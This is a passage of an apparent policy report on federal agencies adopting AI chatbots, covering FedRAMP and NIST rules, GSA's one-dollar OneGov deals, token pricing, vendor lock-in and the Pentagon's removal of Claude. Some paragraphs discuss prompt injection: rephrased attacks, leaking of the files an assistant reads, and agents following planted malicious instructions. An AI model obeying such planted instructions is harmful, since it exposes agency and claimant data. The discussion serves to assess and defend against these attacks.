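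FedRAMP had planned to make its new vulnerability rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It reconsidered after CISA issued a directive on faster patching. FedRAMP concluded that CISA would not accept slow adoption and that providers would have to meet the directive to keep their certification. But Waterman announced no new penalties and did not name any provider that would lose its certification.

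Waterman is right that AI will leave companies less time to repair known flaws. But OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws, so even a provider that patched every known flaw within a day would have been exposed. He also called for faster detection, which would have helped more in this case. Neither faster patching nor faster detection deals fully with prompt injection. A provider may block one form of attack within hours, but an attacker can rephrase the instructions and try again.

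### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST plans to adapt its control catalogue to AI through *overlays*, which are sets of adjustments for particular kinds of system. Waters (2025) reported the plan that August in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*. The project covers five uses, including chatbots and AI agents, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST gave the project that name in October 2026, after the president's order on "super intelligence".

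A draft outline from NIST (2026) describes how its team matches known attacks on AI systems to existing controls, then writes guidance on how to apply each control. The team had proposed controls on input validation, output filtering and penetration testing, all of which could help against prompt injection but are difficult to apply. A conventional program can reject a sentence entered in a date field, but a chatbot has to accept almost any text, so the guidance would need to explain what counts as valid input.

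NIST intended to publish the first full drafts of its overlays by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. As of 20 October, its project page listed nothing newer than the January outline, which covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The overlays for generative AI and agents are due later, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Organizations will apply the overlays as needed, so a finished overlay would not automatically make any test mandatory.

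Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has shown that such testing is possible. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. This kind of comparison would help an authorizing official choose between two chatbots, but FedRAMP's rules on scope and changes do not require providers to supply one.

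### Is model behaviour the agencies' job?

FedRAMP's defenders can reply that Congress never asked the program to judge how a model behaves, and that this job belongs to the agency, which knows how it will use the model.

White House policy follows the same division. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to *high-impact* AI and to stop using it if they cannot reduce the risk properly. The National Law Review explains that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or similar interests. The safeguards include testing before use and monitoring afterward, an assessment of possible harm, trained staff and a way for people to appeal.

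According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a small, short pilot may be exempt from the requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical work.

I think the larger gap is in ordinary office use.

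If a caseworker uses Quill only to polish her letters, it is not high-impact and the required tests do not apply. It becomes high-impact if she starts deciding claims from its summaries of medical files, even though the software is the same and the chief AI officer may not know about the new use. Prompt injection can do harm in either case, because even an assistant that only drafts letters can leak the files it reads.

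A footnote in M-25-21 partly addresses this by asking agencies to update their system authorization and monitoring processes, as necessary, to suit AI. An authorizing official could rely on it to demand a prompt injection test for any chatbot, but the footnote does not name any specific test.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards to their high-impact uses or stop them. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance.

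| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
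| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, HHS, Justice, Commerce, Transportation | Had not posted an updated inventory |

VA's result suggests that a large department can do the work, and VA filled in some of the blanks that Brookings had found in the 2025 inventories. But a completed field shows that the agency reported a safeguard, not that it works. FedScoop also found, in an earlier review of agencies' plans, that agencies differ in how carefully they decide what counts as high-impact.

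The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The new label may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The change also exempted both tools from the required testing, even though Aim had found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

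## What do nominal-price deals change?

Many agencies got their chatbots for a dollar or less. In the second half of 2025, GSA announced OneGov offers from seven AI suppliers, most of them at a flat price per agency, regardless of how many employees used the product. These nominal-price deals made AI much easier to buy for a whole workforce at once, without changing any security rule. They also postponed the real price until staff had got used to the product.

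### The offers and their renewals

The terms below come mainly from the suppliers' announcements, GSA's *OneGov IT* catalogue for agency buyers, and the AI price list GSA updated on 25 November 2026.

| Supplier and product | Price | Unit | Start | End | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | Agency | 6 August 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Half-price tokens until 31 December 2028 |
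| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Agency | 12 August 2025 | 31 October 2026 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Agency | August 2025 | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Still running |
| Microsoft: Copilot | Free for the first year | User with a qualifying Microsoft 365 licence | September 2025 | Varies | Not on the November 2026 price list |
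| Meta: Llama models | Free | None | September 2025 | None | Not on the November 2026 price list |
| xAI: Grok for Government | $0.42 | Department, agency or bureau | 25 September 2025 | March 2027 | Still running |
| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 | Agency | Late 2025 | March 2027 | Still running |

Unlike with the other companies, GSA had no price to negotiate with Meta, because anyone can download and run its Llama models without paying. xAI's offer lasted 18 months, which GSA (2025) called the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement at that point.

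Agencies planning their budgets could not be sure how long the nominal prices would last, because the end dates kept changing. In May 2026, the catalogue listed end dates of 13 August for ChatGPT's price and 31 December for Gemini's. ChatGPT's price lasted until the end of September, but Gemini's lapsed on 15 November. Two days later, GSA's website showed a new end date for Gemini (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

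A low price did not guarantee continued access either. On 27 February 2026, GSA removed Claude from its schedule and its USAi platform because the president had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA restored Claude after a court paused that directive on 26 March (GSA, 2026).

### Was Anthropic's dollar per agency or per user?

Reports disagree about what an agency got for $1. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) both describe the price as $1 per user.

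The original price was per agency, and GSA announced it as "$1 Per Agency". Carahsoft was the only reseller that could sell the deal. Its offer page, *OneGov Initiative*, lists the deal as "Priced per organization", and its purchase guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, has nearly the same wording.

The confusion probably started on GSA's website. The May catalogue listed ChatGPT at "$1 per User", although GSA had announced a price of $1 per participating agency. Will got the news of Claude's extension from an update to the same site. The extension might have switched to a price per user for its final month, but neither GSA nor Anthropic seems to have announced this. For an agency with 10,000 employees, the two prices differ by $9,999 a year, which is very little compared with the ordinary price.

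### How a low price widens the gap

OpenAI's licence fee gives an idea of that ordinary price. The company said in September 2026 that it would waive a fee of $15 per user per month for government customers, as Will reported. Without the waiver, an agency with 10,000 users would owe 10,000 × $15 × 12, or $1.8 million a year. Usage charges would probably be extra, and the fee may have been different when agencies first signed up in 2025, but $1.8 million is the right order of magnitude for what the $1 price replaced.

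An agency that wants to spend $1.8 million has to find the money, justify the purchase to its finance office and compare rival products. These steps aren't a security review, but they take months, which gives the security team time to start work and raise objections before anyone signs. At a price of $1, the agency doesn't have to find the money, so the security team can lose some of that time.

Nominal prices can also exempt orders from the requirement to get quotes. According to GSA's catalogue, OneGov orders must still follow the normal procedures for its schedule, including getting quotes, but those procedures have long exempted very small orders. Below the *micro-purchase threshold*, which was $10,000 when the first deals began and rose to $15,000 that October, an agency could order from any supplier on the schedule without asking the others for quotes. Because the threshold is based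 on price, a one-dollar order for 10,000 people falls below it.

A price per agency also gives buyers no financial reason to start small, because additional accounts cost nothing. GSA advises buyers to begin with a small group of users and measure the results. Yet Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that more than 120 orders had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). That averages about 28,000 people per order.

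The offers also had a deadline. After 12 months, an agency would have to sign a paid contract with OpenAI or lose access. In August 2025, FedScoop wrote that the new financial incentive seemed to be "daring government officials to move quickly" and approve the technology. A former GSA employee and another person familiar with the matter said officials now had a reason to hurry both their own ATOs and the FedRAMP review.

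Each month of security review left an agency with one month less at the nominal price. Waiting for ChatGPT's first FedRAMP certification used up 156 of the 365 days (43%), and waiting for the Moderate certification used up 264 (72%). The price ended up lasting eight weeks longer than a year, but an official deciding in autumn 2025 couldn't have counted on that. Claude's terms were stricter, since both the offer and the access ended on a fixed date, originally 10 August 2026. An agency whose review took nine months would have had three months of use.

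It is harder to show that the deadline changed anyone's decision. HHS's plan to approve ChatGPT within weeks fits the theory, but the department had already piloted its own chatbot and might have moved fast at any price. FedScoop's sources described an incentive but did not name an official who cut a review short because of it.

A cheap official account may also keep some staff from using private ones, but only while the deal lasts. FedScoop warned in August 2026 that taking the tools away might lead to more unapproved use.

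### What is the $1.4 billion measured against?

In September 2026, GSA put OneGov's savings at about $1.68 billion. About $1.4 billion of this came from AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee.

GSA has not published the prices behind the $1.4 billion figure. Since agencies paid almost nothing for most of these products, it must be close to the full value that GSA assigned to them. That value is high, because $400 would pay for more than two years of a ChatGPT licence at $15 a month, and the oldest deal had been running for only 13 months. GSA may have used a higher list price, or counted an employee with access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude three times. The total may also include Microsoft's discounts, which apply to much more expensive contracts.

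A discount saves money only if the buyer would otherwise have paid more. An agency that would have bought 2,000 licences at full price, and instead got 10,000 for a dollar, saved the cost of 2,000. If that ratio was typical, the government saved about $280 million. Nobody has published the number of licences agencies would have bought, so the true saving could be much higher or lower.

The same caution applies to the next round of savings. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, government customers would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for usage that would cost $2.5 billion at list price.

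### From a dollar to a meter

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced their $1 prices with usage charges. OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months, with no platform fee or minimum order. Anthropic followed on 27 October, four days before its old offer expired, with a 40% discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API, also with no minimum. Google has kept its 47-cent price for now, but customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends, according to Carahsoft's Gemini page, as reported by FedScoop.

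Both new agreements charge by the *token*, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The supplier charges for the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so asking a short question about a long file can cost more than having the model write a long letter from scratch.

Suppose the pensions agency has 10,000 employees and Quill's vendor charges $5 per million tokens after the discount. A caseworker who uses Quill to polish letters uses 200,000 tokens a month, which costs the agency $1. One who has it read whole case files uses 20 million, which costs $100. With 9,000 light users and 1,000 heavy ones, the agency pays $109,000 a month, 92% of it for the heavy users. If 1,000 of the light users start using Quill on whole case files, the monthly bill rises to $208,000. The yearly cost goes from about $1.3 million to $2.5 million, with no change in the number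 of accounts.

Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, described this problem when she wrote that "a small group of power users" can drive costs out of proportion. Wilkinson also cites the research firm Gartner, which finds such bills hard to predict because suppliers are not open about how they count and charge for tokens. GSA praises pricing that "scales with actual use", which does spare agencies from paying for idle accounts. On its buying page, GSA also warns that usage costs can grow quickly and tells agencies to set limits and review their consumption.

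GSA described OpenAI's new terms as "stable, discounted pricing", but the published terms fix only the discount. If a supplier raises its list price by 20%, the half-price rate also rises by 20%. The rate could also fall, since AI companies have often cut the price of older models.

Charging by the token restores the budget check that the one-dollar price removed, but staff have now had a year to get used to the tools. Anthropic reports that use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, most of it while the one-dollar price applied. If an agency now caps usage to control its bill, some employees may switch to their private accounts for the rest of the month.

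Under the new deals, agencies can still buy a product at a government-wide discount before FedRAMP has certified it. GSA's November price list names Claude Enterprise as the discounted product, but Anthropic said in its announcement a month earlier that Claude Enterprise was still "in process" for a FedRAMP Moderate authorization.

### Microsoft's free upgrades

The government had accepted a similar offer a few years earlier. In August 2021, after Russian hackers stole files from federal agencies in the SolarWinds attack, President Biden called technology executives to the White House and asked for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. The company also let agencies use the security tools in G5, its most expensive government licence, free for up to a year. ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

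Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence. The retail price of G5 was nearly 60% higher, and agencies had resisted upgrading for years, partly because they already had security tools from other companies. Microsoft had recently offered a free trial of one auditing tool, but fewer agencies accepted than it wanted. This time it sent consultants to install the upgrades and train staff. One former sales leader recalled being told to get the software "installed, operational and connected" so that customers would renew.

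According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that took the offer, including all the military branches, moved to G5 and began paying for it in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. ProPublica does not give a total for what they paid. At retail prices, an agency that had been spending $10 million a year on G3 would have owed almost $16 million a year for G5 once the free upgrade ended. Large departments presumably negotiated lower prices. They could also save money by dropping other companies' security tools, which Microsoft's salespeople encouraged them to do. Executives at two competitors, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica that their companies had lost federal business.

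Microsoft replied that its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration. Steve Faehl, who leads security for its federal business, said agencies were free to use other suppliers and kept the upgrades because they performed well. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer at the time, defended the choice on similar grounds. These accounts may be true, and the tools may have stopped attacks, but the managers who planned the offer correctly expected most customers to end up paying.

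Dudley compares this history to the OneGov AI deals under the heading "There's no such thing as a free lunch". The comparison is fair as to method, but Microsoft started from a stronger position because it was adding features to software that agencies already ran, whereas in 2025 an agency could choose among several chatbots that all cost next to nothing. It is too early to say how many agencies will keep paying for them. The closest match is Microsoft's own OneGov offer, which combines a free year of Copilot with 70% off the upgrade from G3 to G5.

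### Is a nearly free product legal?

Federal agencies can't simply accept free work. The Antideficiency Act bars them from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, and it restricts "voluntary services" because a supposed volunteer might later demand payment. In 1947 the office now called GAO made an exception for *gratuitous services*, provided that both sides agree in writing beforehand that the donor waives payment. Microsoft used such agreements for its consultants, according to a later ProPublica article. It gave away the software differently, as a "100% discount" on agencies' existing contracts.

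Charging a dollar probably avoids this problem in the AI deals. An agency that pays a dollar under a GSA contract has bought the product, along with training and technical support, at an agreed price. The supplier could not later bill the agency for the year that the dollar covered.

The rules on gifts fit these deals less well. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, government employees may not accept anything of value from a company that has or wants government business. This usually means meals or tickets. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that the rule could also cover Microsoft's upgrades, which he compared to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it one. He knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Microsoft answered that such discounts are common practice and that contract staff on both sides had reviewed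 them. Nagle's argument looks weaker still when applied to OneGov, because GSA negotiated the prices and announced them publicly, and they benefit agencies rather than individual officials.

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that companies giving products to the government should not have to go through the usual vendor process or sign its conflict-of-interest form.

Fair competition is the most serious legal question. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told ProPublica that Microsoft's free services had let the government bypass a competitive process and locked it in for future purchases. In a March 2026 paper on OneGov, she pointed to the acquisition regulation's warning about *buying-in*, where suppliers bid below cost to win business. The regulation does not ban the practice, but directs contracting officers to guard against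 it, for example by agreeing prices for later years at the outset. The original one-dollar deals had no published price for a second year. The token deals come closer to setting later prices in advance, with a discount that lasts more than two years.

GSA denies in its catalogue that OneGov limits competition or creates lock-in. It says it sets up the agreements through competitive processes and that agencies can still choose the products that suit them. Agencies can choose between ChatGPT and Gemini, but that freedom helps much less if a small company has a better tool for pension letters and can't afford to give it away for a year.

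Antitrust law would be a harder route for such a company. Christopher Sagers, a law professor at Cleveland State University, told ProPublica that Microsoft might have engaged in illegal "exclusionary conduct" by using a dominant position to shut out rivals, which Microsoft disputes. Microsoft at first said that the White House had reviewed its offer for antitrust concerns, but withdrew the statement after Tim Wu, the adviser it had spoken to, denied approving anything. When a case rests on low prices, US courts require proof that a company sold below cost and was likely to recover its losses later by charging more. At least five suppliers have made nearly the same offer, so it would be difficult to show that any one of them could later charge enough to recover its losses. No court appears to have ruled on the OneGov AI deals.

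### The case for cheap trials

Defenders of the deals see them as a sensible way to buy a technology that nobody in government knew well. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try the tools before committing to a long purchase. Her predecessor, Josh Gruenbaum, preferred a short first term because the technology was still changing, which is a good reason to avoid a five-year contract. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said OneGov had been "tremendous" for proving value, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

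For a while, an agency could have tried ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity side by side for a total of $3.14. A careful agency would have learned more from this than from a sales presentation. But according to Carahsoft, the one-dollar Claude deal included only the Haiku and Sonnet models, not Opus, Anthropic's more powerful line. A trial also doesn't need to involve an entire department. An agency can run a small pilot on published documents while its security team does its review.

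The second argument is that the deals give the government more bargaining power. Stanton said that when agencies buy separately, the government pays for duplicate work and loses leverage. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected the trial year to help with renewals because both sides would know how much agencies had used the tools and what it cost to supply them. Smeltzer said that some agencies had already used the offers to negotiate their own contracts, though she expected prices to "eventually increase".

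The first renewals went better for agencies than Tillipman had predicted. She wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" because staff would by then depend on the tools and changing supplier would be disruptive. OpenAI halved its token prices and asked for no commitment, Anthropic offered 40% off seven weeks later, and Google did not change its price. Competition among the suppliers seems to have helped, since an agency unhappy with one offer could consider the others.

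A half-price deal still depends on a list price that the supplier sets, and agencies are paying far more than a dollar. The two discounts can't be compared directly, because one model may use twice as many tokens as another for the same task. Negotiations will be harder around the end of 2028, when both token deals expire within weeks of each other and some agencies will have relied on these products for more than three years.

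## How hard is it to change supplier afterwards?

When the token deals expire around the end of 2028, an agency can bargain only if it could realistically switch suppliers. *Vendor lock-in* means that leaving a supplier is so hard that the customer stays even on worse terms. It can also weaken security review, as it did when agencies' dependence on GCC High helped Microsoft get the product authorized.

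### What ties an agency to an AI supplier?

If the pensions agency wanted to replace Quill with a rival, it might have to deal with six kinds of tie.

| Tie | What leaving involves | Strength compared with older software |
|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations and custom assistants | Exporting the conversations and copying each assistant's instructions | Weaker |
| Connections to case files | Rebuilding and testing each connection | Weaker |
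| Staff habits | Learning which mistakes the new model makes | Mixed |
| Agents built with the supplier's tools | Rewriting and retesting them | About the same |
| Bundling with office software | Paying separately for a rival that works less closely with the office software | About the same |
| Security approval | Finding a certified rival and getting an ATO that covers it | The same or stronger |

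The ties at the top of the table are weaker because language models work with ordinary text. A custom assistant is often little more than a page of instructions and some reference files, which staff can copy into another product. An agency that leaves a payroll system, by contrast, may have to convert years of records from the supplier's format. The agency using Quill would not have to move the claimants' files that Quill reads, because it keeps them in its own system.

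Replacing the model itself can take minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quotes a source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on classified military networks. Most of the work comes afterward. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. These mistakes can be harder to notice than a missing button in a new word processor. A caseworker, for example, may not notice that a new model has misread a medical history.

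Agents are harder to move to a new supplier than chats because small differences between models add up over many steps. If an agent takes ten steps and its model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 90% of jobs without a mistake. With a replacement that is right 97% of the time, it completes about 74%. The agency would have to test the whole process again and probably rewrite parts of it.

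Bundling works much as it did before AI. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, works inside the office programs staff already have open. A rival chatbot may be better, but an agency that buys it still has to pay for the office software.

Security approval also favours the current supplier. A law-firm analysis on JD Supra calls FedRAMP authorization an "initial gating item" for companies that sell AI through the cloud. A certified supplier can add new models by sending a notice, while an uncertified rival has to get certified from scratch. An agency that rents models through a certified cloud avoids much of this problem if the rival's model is on the cloud company's approved list.

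These costs give the supplier room to raise its price. Suppose the pensions agency pays $109,000 a month for Quill and has 1,000 heavy users. If each user needs ten hours to adjust to an equally good rival, and their time costs $60 an hour, the agency loses $600,000 of staff time. Rebuilding 20 agents at $25,000 each adds $500,000. The total of $1.1 million is about $46,000 a month over a two-year contract, so Quill's vendor could raise its price by up to 42% before the agency would save money by leaving. Without the agents, the limit would be 23%.

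### What GAO found in ordinary software

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) examined *restrictive licences*, which limit how agencies can use software in the cloud. GAO divided 26 agencies into three groups by their spending on software and outside services, randomly picked two agencies from each group, and selected 11 IT investments from those six agencies. It interviewed officials and checked their accounts against documents where it could. The sample is too small to represent the whole government.

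Five of the six agencies had run into restrictive practices. Three had to repurchase licences they already owned to use them in the cloud. Two faced extra fees for running a supplier's software on another company's cloud, and one had to pay a conversion fee. Suppliers required or encouraged three agencies to run software on the suppliers' own clouds. One contractor moved an agency's data into a supplier's cloud and, when the contract ended, made the agency pay to regain ownership of the data.

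None of the agencies could say how much more the restrictions had cost them. Officials also told GAO that they had seen few such practices and did not consider them a significant problem. The report is therefore good evidence that lock-in happens in government, but not of how large a problem it is. GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) had found similar restrictions in all three defense components it examined and in two of six investments.

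Some officials said their agencies were effectively locked in to large cloud companies, even though their contracts did not explicitly restrict switching. They said they had configured their software to work with those companies' services, and changing it would cost too much. An agency that builds AI agents with one company's tools could end up in the same position, even if its contract lets it leave at any time.

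### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the government tried to drop Anthropic, a major AI supplier, at short notice. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil since the previous autumn. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

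The dates below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 27 February | President Trump tells every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gives the Pentagon and similar users six months |
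| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal judge in California pauses the orders |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to pause a parallel designation under a different law |
| 27 August | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
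| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The law that Hegseth cited in March defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon argued that no vendor should be able to insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful military uses, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, also feared that Claude might stop working during a mission.

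Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. It also said it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access. Two of the three appeals judges reached a different result under the other law, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their ruling.

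The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold access or set conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. That is a fair point about any supplier the military can't quickly replace, but it doesn't settle whether Hegseth was right to designate this one.

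MeriTalk reports that, for now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts and contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors may still use it for other work, and civilian agencies may use it too. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November.

### Days for a chatbot, months for classified work

Civilian agencies quickly cut off access to Anthropic's models. On the day of the president's order, GSA suspended the models on USAi and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. VA suspended its access on 3 March, and Treasury had removed the models by the end of that week. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to authorize a Claude model.

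These dates show how fast an agency can turn off a chatbot, which is easier than replacing the work it did. On 2 March, HHS was still telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

Contractors had to react too, and one company with a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products already made partly with Claude.

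Classified military work was much harder to move. Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) attributes partly to how easily it ran on Amazon's cloud. A defense official conceded that rivals were "just behind" on specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

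Estimates of the time needed varied widely. Defense One's sources expected the military to go at least three months without an equally powerful tool on those networks, and said a replacement could take a year or longer. In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification alone would take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

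The same report describes the early effects. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift through data. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software, because many of its prompts and workflows were created with Claude Code. Some users delayed the change, and one federal chief information officer planned to, hoping for a settlement.

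OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. On 1 May, 63 days after the president's order, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). But these contracts did not move any existing work, and each new model still needed security approval.

As of 11 September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on 1 September, so the move would finish about a month late and take roughly seven months. That is much faster than Saunders's estimate for certification, though the Pentagon had a direct order from the president and more money than most agencies.

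The seven months are only a rough measure of how technically difficult the switch was, because the lawsuits made the deadline uncertain, although the California judge's order never stopped the Pentagon from moving to other suppliers. Users who expected a settlement also had a reason to wait. Moving the work to new models doesn't guarantee that they do it as well as the old ones.

Nobody appears to have published the total cost to the government. Anthropic told the court that, if the restrictions stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. These are the company's estimates of its own losses, and they are little help in estimating what agencies spent on staff time, new software and testing.

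### What OMB wants in AI contracts

White House policy already asks agencies to plan for leaving an AI supplier. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memo known as M-25-22, sets out protections at three stages:

- When an agency asks for bids, it should state its interest in proposals that reduce lock-in.
- The contract must, where applicable, include terms that keep the cost of switching from becoming prohibitive. These can cover knowledge transfer, data and model portability, rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing.
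- Once the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should agree with the supplier on how to transfer its data and in what format.

Knowledge transfer would help the pensions agency most if Quill's vendor had built the agency's agents, because a new supplier would need to know how they worked. The agency could take its conversations, instructions and test questions to the new supplier, but OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to hand over a commercial model. Meta's Llama models are an exception because they can be downloaded.

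Price transparency would let an agency compare offers before depending on one, though it would not protect the agency from a price increase. A footnote in the memo suggests favouring suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements and *tying* (making one product a condition of getting another). The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum spend. Microsoft's free Copilot offer required a Microsoft 365 licence, so it looks more like tying.

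The memo does not cover some of the systems where lock-in is likely to be strongest. It exempts national security systems, so it would not have applied to the classified systems that took months to move off Claude. It also exempts AI embedded in common commercial products that have substantial uses besides AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. A separately sold assistant like Copilot is probably covered, since AI is its main purpose, but AI features included in office software may not be.

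There is little public evidence that contracts contain these protections. GSA (2025) said the one-dollar Claude deal supported M-25-22, but the key features in its announcement were the price and technical help with adoption. The contract itself may include more. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to extensions exercised after that date, so it did not initially bind the August deals. No agency seems to have published a count of AI contracts with portability or knowledge-transfer terms. In 2024, GAO found that none of the six agencies it reviewed had fully developed guidance for managing restrictive licences or clearly made anyone responsible for managing them.

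### Would several suppliers on one platform solve the problem?

Supporters of shared platforms can cite USAi as an example. When GSA removed Claude, other companies' models remained available on USAi, so a caseworker who used the platform only for drafting could have switched to one of them the same day.

Having a second supplier works well for ordinary chat, but much less well for agents. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had rivals to Claude on its unclassified networks, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A senior official still conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, because those rivals were not yet available for classified work. A second supplier helps only if it is approved for the same data and has been tested on the same tasks.

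GAO's report also suggests that having several suppliers may not prevent lock-in. All five agencies that reported restrictive practices had cloud contracts with more than one provider, so they could run new software elsewhere. Yet some officials at these agencies described themselves as locked in because they had already built their systems around one company's services.

A shared platform such as USAi can also lock agencies in. An agency that connects its case files to USAi can change models easily, but it would have to rebuild those connections if it left the platform. GSA now charges agencies to use USAi. GSA can also remove a model from every agency on the platform with one decision, as it did in February.

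An agency can reduce these risks by keeping its instructions and test cases in its own files and regularly running them on a second model. The pensions agency could do this with a few hundred old letters whose correct summaries it already knows. It would then have some idea of how much better or worse a replacement would be before it had to choose one. But somebody has to repeat the tests when either model changes, and that work is easy to put off while the current supplier is cheap.

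## Which safeguards could apply while a review is pending?

An agency that starts using a chatbot before FedRAMP certifies it can still limit what data staff enter, how many people use it and how long it runs. These *interim controls* don't replace the missing review, but they reduce the harm an undiscovered flaw could cause and make the product easier to drop if the review goes badly. US agencies already use some of these controls. Others are in use abroad, or exist only as separate parts that nobody has combined.

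### An approval with conditions and an end date

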